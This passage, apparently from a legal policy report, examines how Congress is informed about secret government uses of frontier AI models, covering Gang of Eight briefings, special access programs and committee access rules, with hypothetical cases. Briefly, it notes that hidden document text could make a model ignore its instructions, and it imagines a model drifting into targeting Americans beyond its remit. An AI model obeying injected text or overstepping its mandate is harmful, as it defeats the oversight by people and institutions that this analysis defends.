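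Officials justify these briefings by citing the clause on "due regard" for protecting sensitive sources and methods. James Clapper, as nominee for Director of National Intelligence, wrote that the clause gave him some latitude in how, but not whether, to inform the committee. He thought it could be appropriate to brief only the chairman and vice chairman at first, in the most exceptional cases. Congress reads the clause in much the same way. Some critics consider the practice unlawful because no statute provides for it.

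### Case C: a model runs the influence operation

In Case C, a model writes posts for invented personas to sway opinion in a foreign country. If the CIA ran this operation, it would need a finding, because the purpose is to influence political conditions abroad and the American role is hidden. The finding would name the CIA but probably not the AI company, because the clause on outside participants excludes government contractors, and a company that licensed its model to the CIA would be one. The statute does not require the finding to describe the operation's methods.

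The committees might have a better chance of hearing about the model if the CIA introduced it after the operation had begun. Suppose a dozen officers wrote the posts by hand for a year before the model took over. The President must report any significant change to an approved covert action, and any significant new undertaking under an existing finding. To decide whether an undertaking is significant, he must consider six factors, including risk to life, cost, a need for wider authorities and possible damage to diplomatic relations. A model could well be cheaper than the officers and need no new authority. The main argument for reporting it would be diplomatic, since a model that improvises across thousands of conversations could embarrass the United States in ways its operators did not foresee. None of the six factors concerns whether software has taken over decisions that people used to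 make.

Section 3093 also prohibits covert action intended to influence American politics, public opinion or media. Some of the people arguing with the personas could be Americans, but reaching them by accident would not breach the ban, which depends on intent. A harder case would be a model that began targeting American commentators because they influenced opinion in the target country. The CIA could say that it had never intended this, but that defense would weaken once its officers had noticed and let the model continue. The committees would need the model's logs to find out when the officers noticed.

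The President could tell only the eight leaders about Case C if he judged the circumstances extraordinary. The operation would not obviously meet the 1991 standard, because invented personas put few lives at risk unless local people are helping to run them. If he did limit the notification, the other committee members would receive the general description, which might cover the influence operation but not its use of AI.

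If a military command ran the same personas, the intelligence committees might not receive a finding. A peacetime campaign in a friendly country would not fit well with the negotiators' description of traditional military activities. But the Congressional Research Service also says that clandestine military operations in cyberspace are not covert action, and the Pentagon's lawyers could count an online campaign as one of those operations.

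### Case A: a capability without an operation

In Case A, the NSA discovers that an unreleased commercial model can break into well-defended networks. The test does not influence anything abroad, so it is not a covert action, and the President cannot use section 3093 to limit notification to eight congressional leaders. If the test is an intelligence activity, section 3092 requires officials to inform the intelligence committees and has no provision for notifying a smaller group instead. If it is not an intelligence activity, the committees may have no right to hear about it. If the CIA later used the model to secretly sabotage a foreign network, the operation would require a finding, and the President could limit notice of that finding to the eight leaders.

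An official who wanted to confine the test result to eight people would have to rely on custom or on the "due regard" clause. Custom offers some support, because the Congressional Research Service noted in 2023 that officials also brief the Gang of Eight on sensitive intelligence activities other than covert action, although the statute does not address this. The "due regard" clause helps less than it appears to. When Congress added the words "other exceptionally sensitive matters" in 1991, the accompanying report gave as examples the operational details of military deployments and very delicate diplomatic contacts. The committees do not routinely need such information, but they would need a test score to judge whether the NSA's evaluations were any good.

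The informal route also has fewer safeguards. A president who restricts a finding must give written reasons, revisit the decision and tell the other committee members that the finding exists. An NSA director who briefs only the eight leaders about a model has no such duties under section 3093, even though his legal basis for excluding the other members is weaker. In 2011, David Petraeus, then the nominee to lead the CIA, told the Senate Intelligence Committee that any limited notification must be reconsidered within 180 days. The statute applies that rule only to covert action, but a committee could ask the NSA director to promise the same for AI.

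Even 180 days would be a long time for Case A. The government's early access lasts 30 days at most, so the model might have been on sale for months by the first review.

### The warrantless surveillance program

The most disputed use of the eight-member briefing was for an NSA program. In the weeks after the 11 September 2001 attacks, President George W. Bush authorized the NSA to intercept, without court orders, international communications involving people with suspected links to al Qaeda, even when one end was in the United States. Bush acknowledged the program in December 2005 and said officials had briefed congressional leaders on it more than a dozen times. Some of those leaders said the briefings were limited to the Gang of Eight and that officials had forbidden them to tell anyone else in Congress, including other members of the intelligence committees.

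Senator Jay Rockefeller, a Democrat, became vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee in January 2003. He attended a briefing on 17 July 2003 and wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney by hand the same day. Media Matters (2006) quoted the letter, in which Rockefeller wrote that he was "neither a technician, nor an attorney" and that the security restrictions left him unable to consult staff or counsel. He therefore felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities". The journalist James Risen found no evidence that Cheney ever replied, according to a passage from his book *State of War* reproduced by EFF, a digital rights group.

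Rockefeller kept a copy of the letter and released it after the program became public, as UPI (2005) reported. The administration had cited the briefings as evidence that Congress had vetted the program. Several Democrats answered that they had never approved it, according to Shrader of the Associated Press. Senator Pat Roberts, the Republican who chaired the committee, countered that senators have significant tools for influencing the executive. "Feigning helplessness is not one of those tools," he said in a statement quoted by The Washington Times (2005). Rockefeller did have formal powers, but his complaint was that he did not understand the program well enough to know whether to use them. A leader who heard only a model's benchmark score could be in the same position.

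In January 2006, Representative Jane Harman, the ranking Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, wrote to Bush that briefing only some committee members violated the National Security Act. beSpacific's *Limited Congressional Briefings on NSA Spying "Inconsistent With the Law" Says CRS* quotes her letter. Two weeks later, Cumming (2006), an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, reached a similar but more cautious conclusion in *Statutory Procedures Under Which Congress Is To Be Informed of U.S. Intelligence*. Cumming reasoned from public descriptions that the program collected intelligence and so fell outside the definition of covert action. If so, limiting notice to the eight leaders "would appear to be inconsistent with the law".

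Cumming also wrote that the executive could defend itself by citing the "due regard" clause and by pointing out that committee leaders had accepted restricted briefings in the past. He found that the first defense required a broader concession than Congress had made. Its 1980 concession covered sensitive aspects of a program, but not the program's existence.

In a letter published by the Federation of American Scientists, Peter Hoekstra, the Republican chairman of the House committee, objected that the Service should not speculate about highly classified matters. Cumming had worked only from public information, but Dennis Blair, President Obama's first Director of National Intelligence, later supported his conclusion. The Federation reported that Blair, in written answers to the Senate committee before his confirmation, said the NSA program was not a covert action and should not have been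 subject to the eight-member limit.

### The case for small briefings, and the reply

The executive's main argument is that every additional person who knows a secret makes an accidental or deliberate leak more likely. Leon Panetta, then the nominee to run the CIA, wrote in 2009 that it may be prudent to tell only the committees' leaders when disclosure would put lives at risk. Small briefings are also quick to arrange, which matters when an operation is hours away, and they may reassure a foreign service that has shared a source on condition that few people know. Supporters add that the eight can act on what they hear by taking objections straight to the President.

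Harman replied that the eight cannot take notes, consult their lawyers or discuss the matter with committee colleagues. Other critics say that administrations have overused the procedure and told the eight too little for meaningful oversight. The negotiators also expected the executive branch to be equally strict about how many of its own people knew. If hundreds of officials and contractors know about a program, the risk of telling a few more members of Congress is hard to treat as a decisive reason to exclude them.

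The executive's arguments apply unevenly to a test like the one in Case A. The developer and the NSA's testers learn the result, so it is hard to argue that the committees are too large a group to trust with it. Urgency could justify calling only the eight leaders on the night of an alarming result, but not keeping the committees uninformed a month later. The argument for protecting methods is much stronger for an undisclosed software flaw than for the score. Officials could give the full committees the score and then describe the flaw to a smaller group.

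### The November 2026 briefing

A recent briefing shows that officials still use the Gang of Eight for matters outside covert action. The Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers briefed on Nvidia affair as security concerns mount* (2026) reports that Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, confirmed on 9 November 2026 that senior intelligence officials had briefed the eight on a security concern at Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had admitted to an affair with Alice Huang, a former technology executive whom US authorities had identified as a Chinese intelligence asset. The two are not related. Jensen Huang has since told legislators that he did not believe she was an asset, and the Chinese foreign ministry called the allegation unfounded.

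Officials originally scheduled the meeting to discuss the war in Iran, according to CNN reporting relayed by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 (2026). The same sources said the FBI had first raised its concern about Alice Huang with lawmakers almost a year earlier. A suspected foreign intelligence operation is a counterintelligence matter, so the general duty to inform both committees applied rather than the eight-member limit in section 3093.

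About two weeks after Jeffries asked for a full briefing on Nvidia, officials from the CIA, the FBI, the NSA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence expanded the briefings to include staff from both intelligence committees and the chamber leaders' offices, The Wall Street Journal's *No Evidence China Orchestrated Jensen Huang's Affair, Officials Brief Congress* reported. The officials said there was no evidence that Chinese intelligence had directed Alice Huang to spy on Jensen Huang. The agencies included aides far sooner than they had in the surveillance case.

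Both committees requested a classified memo on the matter but still did not receive it, according to CBS News' *Chinese intel may have surveilled Alice Huang amid affair with Nvidia CEO*. The Vice President and several cabinet members had received the memo in the spring. Representative Jim Himes, the ranking Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee and one of the eight, complained on CNN at the end of November that they did not know whether the FBI had opened a counterintelligence investigation of Alice Huang. "We do not have all the facts," he said, quoted in RedState's *What Was Nvidia's Board Told About Alice Huang That Congress Hasn't Been* (2026).

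Informal briefings also leave the timing to the executive. In 2012 the FBI investigated Petraeus, by then the CIA's director, over an affair, and the committees received no notice before his resignation became public. The Congressional Research Service observed that an affair is not in itself an intelligence activity, although the inquiry had begun with the possible hacking of his email, which could have compromised intelligence. An agency that learned of a weakness at an AI developer through a similar inquiry could likewise argue that the matter was not an intelligence activity.

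### What eight briefed leaders can do

The eight cannot veto a covert action, and Senator Howard Baker secured a provision in 1980 to make that clear. They can object, and some observers believe an administration would think carefully before going ahead against their united opposition. But the eight come from both parties and may not agree. When Himes met Jensen Huang privately on 2 December, Rick Crawford, the Republican chairman of Himes's committee, called the meeting inappropriate because Crawford wanted to pursue the matter in a classified setting, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's Huang meets with top Democrat on House Intelligence Committee*. A leader briefed on Case A could also approach the model's developer privately. The developer would know the result, though its agreement with the government might forbid discussing it.

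The leaders could also try to share what they learn with the rest of their committees. The Congressional Research Service found no statute restricting this, and the sponsors in 1980 expected them to do it, but in practice officials have made silence a condition of the briefing. Written material is easier to share, because the committees' rules, as Cumming described them in 2006, give every member access to any paper the committee receives. ODNI's directive requires officials to follow an oral notification with a written one, so a chair who has been told about a model orally has good reason to ask for the document.

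A leader who had learned about the model in Case A could also legislate in general terms, for example by proposing a bill that requires the NSA to report every evaluation of a covered frontier model to both full committees. Other members could vote for it without knowing about the particular model. But the sponsor could not tell them why the bill was urgent, and might struggle to get it onto a crowded calendar.

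The eight leaders have more financial leverage over covert action than over model testing. The CIA usually starts a covert action with money from a contingency reserve, which Congress refills each year. The committee leaders could urge their colleagues not to refill it, but those colleagues would need to know something about the operation to be persuaded. The law also bars intelligence agencies from spending on an activity for which Congress has denied funds. The NSA pays for its model evaluations from existing appropriations, not a separate reserve, so the leaders would have to seek a restriction in the agency's ordinary budget. They could ask Congress to bar spending on any evaluation of a covered frontier model until the NSA had reported the previous one to both committees.

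## Special access programs and compartmented briefings

A restricted notice to the Gang of Eight usually concerns one operation. Officials can keep a whole line of work from most of Congress for years by putting it in a special access program, which is open only to people they have approved individually. The Pentagon runs its programs under title 10 of the U.S. Code, which governs the armed forces. The intelligence community has a parallel system of controlled access programs under title 50, which contains the National Security Act. Different committees hear about each system, but agencies could use the same AI model in both.

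### How a model gets into a program

Under the Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Policy* (2024), officials may create a special access program when the threat to particular information is exceptional and ordinary classification would not protect it well enough. They therefore have to decide which information about a model needs this protection. A publicly sold model would be unlikely to qualify, but a version that an agency had trained further on classified data might. Test results could qualify if they revealed software flaws that the NSA wanted to exploit. The way an agency uses a model is most likely to qualify, because it can reveal the agency's targets and methods.

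The Department of Defense's *Management, Administration, and Oversight of DoD Special Access Programs* (2024) sets out the procedure for protecting new information. An office first asks the Pentagon's Special Access Program Central Office to open a project. Within 45 days, the requesting office must submit a plan that describes the information in plain language, explains why ordinary controls are insufficient, and gives criteria for ending the protection. A working group then considers where the information belongs. If nobody has decided after 210 days, the project normally ends.

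The Deputy Secretary of Defense must approve any new program for information that is "new and novel". The central office's director can add other information to an existing program if the working group agrees. The Pentagon prefers this to creating new programs.

That preference affects what Congress hears. The Pentagon arranges its programs in tiers, from broad "umbrellas" down to compartments and sub-compartments. It must write to the defense committees at least 30 days before creating an umbrella, but the instruction sets no such wait for adding a model to an existing compartment. A frontier model that proposes targets could therefore enter an old targeting program as an upgrade. The central office must tell the committees about changes to the protected information, but it has no deadline.

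The procedure is also slower than AI testing. In Case A, the NSA could use its full 30 days with the unreleased model and return it before the plan for protecting the results was due. Because the NSA belongs to both the Pentagon and the intelligence community, it might be able to put the results in either system.

### Section 119 and the waiver

Section 119 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Special Access Programs*, governs what the Pentagon must tell Congress about these programs. It defines the "defense committees" as the Armed Services and Appropriations committees of both chambers and the defense subcommittees of Appropriations. In 1987 Congress required two annual reports to these committees. One briefly described every program, with its milestones and its past and expected costs. The other justified each new program and identified existing programs that used similar technology. The second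 report would have been a good way for Congress to learn that several programs relied on the same kind of AI.

Both annual duties ended on 31 December 2021, according to a note attached to the section. The text is still in the Code, so a reader who misses the note would overestimate what the Pentagon must report to Congress. The committees can still request the same details when they review the budget. The Pentagon must also notify them 30 days before it starts a special access program, normally report 14 days before it changes a program's classification, and tell them promptly if it changes its criteria for designating programs.

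The section also contains a waiver that lets the Secretary of Defense omit information from a report if he determines that including it would harm national security. He must then give that information, with his reasons, to the chair and ranking member of each defense committee. The Federation of American Scientists counted eight such leaders when it described an earlier version of the Pentagon's instruction. The number could reach twelve if the defense subcommittees have different leaders from the full committees. The Gang of Eight is a different group and has no seats reserved for Armed Services or Appropriations.

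The Pentagon calls a program "waived" when the Secretary has used this power. Only an unacknowledged program, one whose existence is secret, can be waived. Under the Department of Defense instruction, each committee's staff directors and one security manager may also have access to a waived program, but anyone else from Congress needs approval from the Secretary or Deputy Secretary. A Pentagon committee reviews every year, without Congress's involvement, whether each waived program still needs that status.

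The waiver in the statute is narrower than this practice suggests. It covers the contents of the annual reports and of reports on classification changes, but not the 30-day notice of a new program. Congress wrote a broader waiver for the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons. That agency's head may also waive the notice and the waiting period, but must then inform the same committee leaders. Since section 119 has no such clause, the full defense committees have a good argument that they should at least be told when a waived program is about to start. The Pentagon could respond that notifying the chair counts as notifying the committee, or it could send a notice containing little more than a code name.

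### The intelligence community's version

Congress gave itself stronger rights over controlled access programs in a section of the U.S. Code that has no waiver provision. Besides the notice and funding bar already described, the section requires the Director of National Intelligence to brief the intelligence and Appropriations committees and the four party leaders on every such program twice a year, or whenever any of these recipients asks. Each intelligence agency must also send them an annual list of its active compartments and sub-compartments and those it closed during the year. The Director must certify whether each one is justified and give the reasons.

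| | Pentagon special access programs | Intelligence controlled access programs |
|---|---|---|
| Who hears of a new program | Armed Services and Appropriations committees | Intelligence and Appropriations committees, four party leaders |
| When | 30 days before it starts | Before it starts, with no minimum period |
| New compartments in an old program | Pentagon rules specify the 30-day wait only for new umbrellas | Same notice as for a new program |
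| Regular reporting | Annual reports no longer required since the end of 2021 | Briefings twice a year, annual lists of compartments |
| Waiver | Yes, with disclosure to chairs and ranking members | None |

In Case B, an intelligence agency uses a model to rank intercepted messages. If the agency created a compartment for the ranking system, these rules would require it to notify the committees first and include the compartment in its annual list. If it added the model to a compartment that already held the intercepts, the list would not change. The committees would then have to learn about the model from the twice-yearly briefing, which must describe the program's activity but need not cover its software.

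Congress has also set rules for secret programs outside the military, the intelligence agencies and the departments that other laws cover. The U.S. Code section *Congressional oversight of sensitive programs not covered by other provisions of law* requires the body that runs such a program to notify the four party leaders, wait 30 days and brief them before it spends any money. The section applies even to a program established at the President's direction, so it could cover Case D, in which White House staff use a model to plan votes in Congress, if the White House ran that work as a special access program or something similar. The party leaders would then be entitled to a briefing on a system that predicts how their own members will vote. If the White House treated the model as ordinary office software, this section would not require it to notify or brief them.

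### A read-in from the member's side

Suppose a member of the House Armed Services Committee wants to know how the Pentagon uses a frontier model to select targets. If the program is not waived, the member's committee seat is normally enough to qualify for access. The central office completes the access request, and its director or the Deputy Secretary approves it. Until 2021, the Pentagon also asked members five screening questions, and any "yes" led to further inquiry. ClearanceJobs' *Pentagon Removes Screening Questionnaire on Special Access Program* (2021) reported that Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks dropped the questionnaire for members of Congress and professional staff of the defense and oversight committees.

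The member then signs an agreement not to disclose the program. The Department of Defense also applies its general conditions for access to members of Congress. These include a security clearance, which members do not hold, and the department does not explain how it resolves this conflict. Once admitted to an umbrella, the member may see all the compartments and sub-compartments below it except any that are waived. This helps a member who does not know which compartment contains the AI model or what the Pentagon calls it.

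The briefing takes place in a room the Pentagon has approved for it. Any Pentagon employee who wants to brief a member must first notify the central office, so an engineer worried about a model's error rate cannot use this channel discreetly. The office also records what the Pentagon tells Congress, and that record could settle a later argument over whether officials had mentioned the model.

The instruction has no rule on taking notes. A member's notes on the program would contain protected information, so the member should expect to store them under the committee's procedures for such material and not take them back to the office. The committees run those procedures, and the Pentagon checks that they are adequate.

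The Pentagon never admits a member's personal staff to these programs. Each defense and intelligence committee can have one professional aide from each party with access to all the non-waived programs in its jurisdiction, and can request access for others. Each of these aides may have to cover aircraft, satellites and missiles as well as AI. For a waived program, the chair could rely only on the staff director and security manager, who may know no more than the chair about testing a model. The committee could ask the Secretary to admit a specialist, but he could refuse.

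Members from other committees can also get access to non-waived programs. The central office first consults the chair and ranking member of the relevant defense committee, and if either objects, the Secretary or Deputy Secretary decides. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, can get access for a specific project. Its auditors might be the most useful people for a committee to send into an AI program, because they could spend months examining records that a member would see for an hour.

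### The gap between title 10 and title 50

Members of the intelligence committees may see only those Pentagon programs that the Secretary or Deputy Secretary has designated as "intelligence or intelligence related". The Pentagon therefore decides how much of its secret work two of Congress's best-equipped committees can examine. Section 3092 still requires officials to inform the committees of any program that is an intelligence activity, whatever the Pentagon calls it. But the committees would have to know enough about the program to object to the label.

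The defense committees have better protection. Since December 2021, the U.S. Code's *Programs managed under alternative compensatory control measures* has barred the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence from limiting those committees' access to classified programs within their jurisdiction, expressly including controlled access programs. The Armed Services committees could use this clause to ask about a model at the NSA, but they do not receive notice of new controlled access programs, so they might not know to ask. The clause does not give the intelligence committees a matching right to see military programs.

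In its August 2026 report, the Senate Intelligence Committee complained of "siloes between Title 10 and Title 50 special access programs that impede oversight". It gave the example of space, where the Pentagon defends satellites that intelligence agencies operate. The committee particularly valued one-time read-ins, which gave its members access to selected military programs so they could learn how the Pentagon defends those satellites. The defense committees had endorsed these read-ins, so this access depends partly on their goodwill.

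The committee also directed that its annual space briefing be unrestricted, with all compartmented information on the subject available. The head of the National Reconnaissance Office, which builds and operates spy satellites, and the head of the Space Force give this briefing together. This arrangement would be harder to copy for AI because dozens of offices could each be using a model for something different, whereas two officials can speak for most of the government's secret work in space. A briefing on one named model, covering every program that uses it, would be more manageable than one on AI in general.

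General-purpose models are hard to assign to just one of the two titles. A spy satellite or a missile has a limited range of missions, so officials can usually assign it to one. A frontier model could summarize intercepts for the NSA and rank targets for a military command with only its instructions and data changed. Each office would describe the model as part of its own program, and both could be right.

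Software also complicates the rule that intelligence agencies must normally notify Congress before they move a capability from a controlled access program to a Pentagon one. If the NSA gave a military command a copy of a model and kept its own, an NSA lawyer might argue that it had shared the capability without transferring it. The committees could answer that the rule exists so that they learn when a capability leaves the program's control, which also happens when the agency shares a copy.

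### One model in three compartments

Suppose the NSA uses a model to analyze intercepts, a combatant command uses the same model to propose targets for air strikes, and Cyber Command uses it to plan intrusions into foreign networks. The NSA's work is in a controlled access program, the targeting work is in a waived Pentagon program, and the cyber work is in one that is not waived. The Secretary has not designated either military program as intelligence related.

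| Leaders in each chamber | Intelligence analysis | Military targeting | Cyber operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence chair and ranking member | Yes | No | No |
| Armed Services chair and ranking member | No automatic notice | Yes | Yes |
| Appropriations chair and ranking member | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Party leaders | Yes | No | No automatic notice |

Separate rules on notifying Congress of cyber operations might add to the last column. The Appropriations leaders have the fullest view because they are entitled to hear about all three programs. But none of these laws requires an office to name the model its program uses, so an Appropriations chair could read all three files without realizing that the programs used the same model. The party leaders could learn some of what they are not told, because each may nominate one aide for access to the Pentagon's programs, though probably not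 the waived ones.

If Cyber Command found that text hidden in a document could make the model ignore its instructions, the NSA's analysts would need to know at once, because they feed it foreign documents all day. They would depend on someone with access to both compartments to warn them. The intelligence committees could not ask whether the warning had reached the NSA, because they would not know that Cyber Command had the model.

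Suppose the same AI model helps write an NSA report and is also part of a military targeting system. If both the report and the system identify a building as a command post, an officer might treat these as two independent judgments when the model has made the same mistake twice. The Armed Services leaders could examine the targeting system without learning that a model helped write the report, and the intelligence committees, which could examine the report, might not learn how the military used it.

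Before a combatant command can plan with a capability from a special access program, Pentagon lawyers must write a legal review that includes a weapons review. The leaders of the Armed Services committees could request this review and ask what the lawyers knew about the model's errors. The Senate Intelligence Committee's pending bill would require the Director of National Intelligence to report to the intelligence committees on how intelligence agencies use AI in lethal targeting. The report would not have to cover the military's own use.

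The executive branch could also compile a list of every program that uses a given model. The Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence already compare their program names to avoid clashes, so some officials deal with both systems. Those officials would still need to ask each program office which models it runs. Only the Appropriations committees receive notice of new programs from both systems, so they are the natural committees to request the list.

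### How far the security case applies to AI

Compartments limit the damage that one spy or careless employee can do. A spy with access to the NSA's analysis would not automatically learn which networks Cyber Command planned to enter. This protection is valuable when a capability works only if the enemy doesn't know about it. If a foreign government learned which flaw in its systems the model had found, it could fix the flaw within days.

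The argument for a compartment is much weaker when the information is a model's general abilities, which the developer's employees already know in Case A. Some of those employees may have no clearance, and they can change jobs. A compartment around the test score would be hard to justify under the Pentagon's standard, which requires an exceptional threat to the information.

An official could fairly reply that the developer knows less than it appears to. Its employees may never have seen the model work with classified data or the NSA's own hacking tools. They may also not know which results the NSA considers useful, information that a foreign intelligence service would want. Those details deserve protection, and the Pentagon's rules on tiers already encourage officials to put them at the lowest level they can. The committees could still receive a general account of the model's abilities.

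The government also admits company staff to compartments when it needs their work. Contractors can have access to the special access programs they work on, so an engineer from the developer might have access to the targeting program when the chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee does not. That committee has proposed expedited clearances or one-time read-ins for leading AI vendors and researchers, to help them counter foreign threats. It is hard to argue that a one-time read-in is safe enough for a company's researcher but too dangerous for a senator.

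The reasons for a compartment can also stop applying. A plan for protecting new information must include criteria for ending the protection. For a model's test scores, the obvious criterion is the model's public release, because foreign governments can then run their own tests. The defense committees could ask for the criteria when the Pentagon notifies them of a program, and again when the model is released.

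## Which members and staff may see classified AI information

Once a committee has a document about an AI model, Congress's own rules determine who else may read it. These rules differ between the House and the Senate, and between committees in the same chamber. Committee chairs also apply their own need-to-know test, and can be as strict as any NSA official.

### Members of the intelligence committees

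Senate Resolution 400 governs the Senate Intelligence Committee, and clause 11 of House Rule X governs the House Intelligence Committee. Each committee also adopts its own rules. The Senate committee's current rules, printed in the Congressional Record as *U.S. Senate Select Committee on Intelligence Rules of Procedure* (2025), give every member access at all times to all papers the committee receives. The chair therefore cannot show an NSA report on a frontier model to some members and withhold it from others.

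The staff director must also keep a numbered registry of every classified paper the committee holds, and any member may consult it. A new senator on the committee could use it to find out what the committee has on AI testing. An oral briefing would appear there only if it had produced a paper.

Members of the Senate committee may share most classified information with other senators, the House Intelligence Committee or executive officials without anyone's approval. The recipient must be cleared or eligible by office and need the information for an official purpose, and the member must be doing ordinary committee work. In Case A, a member could describe the NSA's finding about the unreleased model to a senator on the Commerce Committee who was drafting a bill on AI testing. The same member would need approval from both the chair and the vice chair before telling a representative on the House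 Armed Services Committee.

A senator who breaks these rules can be referred to the Senate Ethics Committee. The House has a similar ethics procedure and also requires representatives to take an oath once in each Congress before they see anything classified. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026), they swear not to disclose classified information they receive in the course of their House service, except as the House or its rules authorize. House employees take the same oath. Senators do not, and a 1993 attempt to require an oath in both chambers failed.

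### The classified annex

The intelligence committees write a classified annex to the report on each year's intelligence bill. The annex contains the schedule of spending for the intelligence agencies. The bill incorporates this schedule by reference, which gives it the legal status of public law. If the NSA had a separate budget line for testing frontier models, a senator would probably find it there. The line would show what the tests cost, and perhaps some direction from the committee, but not how the models scored.

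The Senate Intelligence Committee gives the annex to both Appropriations committees and the President, and any senator may review it, subject to Resolution 400 and the committee's rules. But committee members face tighter limits on sharing the annex with colleagues outside the committee than on sharing other classified information. Without approval from the chair and vice chair, members may disclose the annex only to the executive branch, the House Intelligence Committee and the Senate Appropriations Committee, and only to people who need it for work on an intelligence spending or authorization bill.

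The senator on the Commerce Committee would therefore have to go and read the annex. Under Resolution 400, a senator who receives the committee's classified material this way may disclose it only in a closed session of the Senate. That makes it hard to build support for an amendment on a secret AI program. The House committee has usually let representatives who have taken the oath read its own annex before the floor vote.

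### The May 2026 markup

Even members with full access to the annex may be unable to debate it. On 20 May 2026, the Senate committee held its markup, the session at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it. Senator Ron Wyden had submitted two annex amendments about intelligence activities that concerned him. Chairman Tom Cotton ruled that Wyden had missed the committee's filing deadlines. Wyden appealed, and Cotton moved to table the appeal, which would end it without a vote on whether the ruling was right. The motion passed 9 to 8, with every Republican in favor and every other member against.

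In his minority views, Wyden wrote that he had submitted the amendments five days before the markup and that the majority had not let him even discuss the underlying activities. In more than twenty-five years on the committee, he could not recall it refusing to consider an amendment to the annex at all, "regardless of when it was submitted." He and Senator Martin Heinrich voted against the bill, citing the lack of debate. They also objected to the activities and to the annex's support for them.

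Cotton's stated reason was procedural. Filing deadlines are useful in this committee because members and cleared aides can study a classified amendment only in secure rooms and may need to ask an agency what the amendment would do. But a late filing does not explain why the senators could not discuss the activities at all, and secrecy could not have been the reason because they were already cleared.

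Wyden and Heinrich did not identify the activities, which may have nothing to do with AI, but the ruling would work the same way for an AI program. In Case B, a senator might want to cut off money for the message-ranking model until the agency had reported its error rate. If the program was secret, she would have to amend the annex, and a one-vote majority could prevent the committee from discussing her proposal.

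The minority on the Senate committee has other options. Five members can call a meeting if the chair refuses to, and the rules appear to let the vice chair authorize an investigation at the request of five members. The eight senators who opposed Cotton's motion would have been enough for either. The majority could outvote them at a meeting, but an investigation could still produce evidence.

The House committee's minority has less power in this respect. Under the Congressional Record's *Rules of the Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence for the 119th Congress* (2025), only the chair can approve an investigation, after consulting the ranking member, and the chair can end it at any time. But anyone who offers an amendment may speak for it for up to five minutes, a protection that might have helped Wyden. Amendments there must also be timely, so a chair might still reject a late one.

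### Members outside the committees

A representative who is not on the House Intelligence Committee must ask for access to its material. The chair decides in consultation with the ranking member. The committee can let the representative read everything, show only part of it, offer a briefing instead, or refuse. It also decides whether the representative may take notes or bring a cleared aide. The executive branch can ask for limits on what outsiders see, and anyone who receives the material must follow the committee's disclosure rules.

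The committee can also bargain for access. According to the Congressional Research Service, it may admit members of another committee to a closed hearing on condition that its own members and staff can attend that committee's classified hearings. This could be useful when the military and the NSA use the same model, because the Armed Services and Intelligence committees would each want to attend the other's hearings.

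Suppose a representative on the Science Committee, which oversees NIST, asks to read an NSA report on a model that NIST has also tested. Her committee work gives her a good argument that she needs to know what the report says. But the chair could decide that a briefing is enough, and a briefing might give her the model's score without the details of how the NSA tested it, which she would need to compare the two agencies' results.

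The House Armed Services Committee has more generous rules, which are meant to "ensure access" to its classified information for any representative who asks and has a need to know. A representative might therefore find it easier to read about the Pentagon's use of a model than about the NSA's, unless the Pentagon had put the material in a special access program. The Senate Intelligence Committee must remind recipients outside the committee of their duty to protect what they receive, and it records which senator received what.

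### The 2013 dispute over telephone records

The House committee's control over access became a public controversy in 2013, after Edward Snowden revealed that the NSA was collecting records of Americans' telephone calls in bulk. The NSA did this under section 215 of the Patriot Act, which Congress had extended in 2011. Before that vote, the Justice Department had sent both intelligence committees a classified paper about the program. The department wanted all members of Congress to have access to the paper, as they had to a similar one before an earlier extension.

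The Senate committee told senators that the paper was available. Representative Justin Amash, a Michigan Republican, revealed in August 2013 that the House committee, under Chairman Mike Rogers, had not told other representatives about the offer. Dozens of representatives first elected in 2010 had therefore voted on the extension without being invited to read how the government was using the law.

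The committee replied that before the vote Rogers had held classified briefings, where all representatives could ask questions. Amash complained that members at such briefings had to guess what to ask. Members would have learned of the bulk collection from a written paper, but might have learned of it at a briefing only if they already suspected it.

In this case the executive branch was willing to inform every member, but a House committee was the obstacle. A law requiring the NSA to report its AI evaluations to the intelligence committees might therefore leave most representatives uninformed. Congress could avoid this by stating in the law that any member may read the reports in a secure room and requiring the committees to announce each new report.

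### Publishing over the President's objection

Both intelligence committees can also make classified information public. The Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Declassifying Intelligence of Public Interest* (2025) describes the steps. Under section 8 of Resolution 400, the Senate committee first votes that disclosure would serve the public interest. It consults the Senate's majority and minority leaders and then notifies the President, who has five days to object in writing and explain why national security outweighs the public interest. If he objects, the full Senate considers the matter in closed session and can approve the disclosure, reject it, or return the decision to the committee.

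The House procedure is similar. The committee votes and notifies the President, who again has five days to object. The committee may then vote to send the matter to the full House with a recommendation. If the House does not approve, the matter goes back to the committee for further review.

Neither chamber appears to have used these powers to override a President. Point of Order (2014), a blog on the law of Congress, found that the full Senate had apparently never voted on a release under section 8, and suggested that the elaborate procedure might be partly why. Later in 2014 the Senate committee published the summary of its report on the CIA's detention and interrogation program, but only after months of negotiation with the executive branch over what to remove. The full report stayed classified. When a plaintiff sued to obtain it, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer told the Senate that the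 committee had not chosen to release it, according to the Congressional Record (2021).

The House committee came closer in 2018. It voted to release a Republican memo about the FBI's surveillance of a former Trump campaign adviser, and President Trump agreed. It then voted to release the Democrats' reply, but Trump objected to parts of it. Two weeks later the committee published a redacted version without taking the dispute to the House floor.

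In Case A, the Senate committee could in theory publish the NSA's finding before the model went on sale. It would need to have the finding, and the five days the President has to object would use up part of a test period that lasts at most 30 days. Getting a majority would be harder, because members of the President's party would have to vote to release something he wanted to keep secret, first in committee and then on the floor. The possibility of a vote might still persuade the NSA to release a summary.

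Congress can also pass a law requiring the executive branch to review particular information for declassification, as it did for intelligence on the September 11 attacks. For AI, such a law could require the NSA to review the results of every pre-release test of a model once that model was on the market. This would come too late to affect the model's release, but other members could then check what the committees had known.

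### What the Speech or Debate Clause protects

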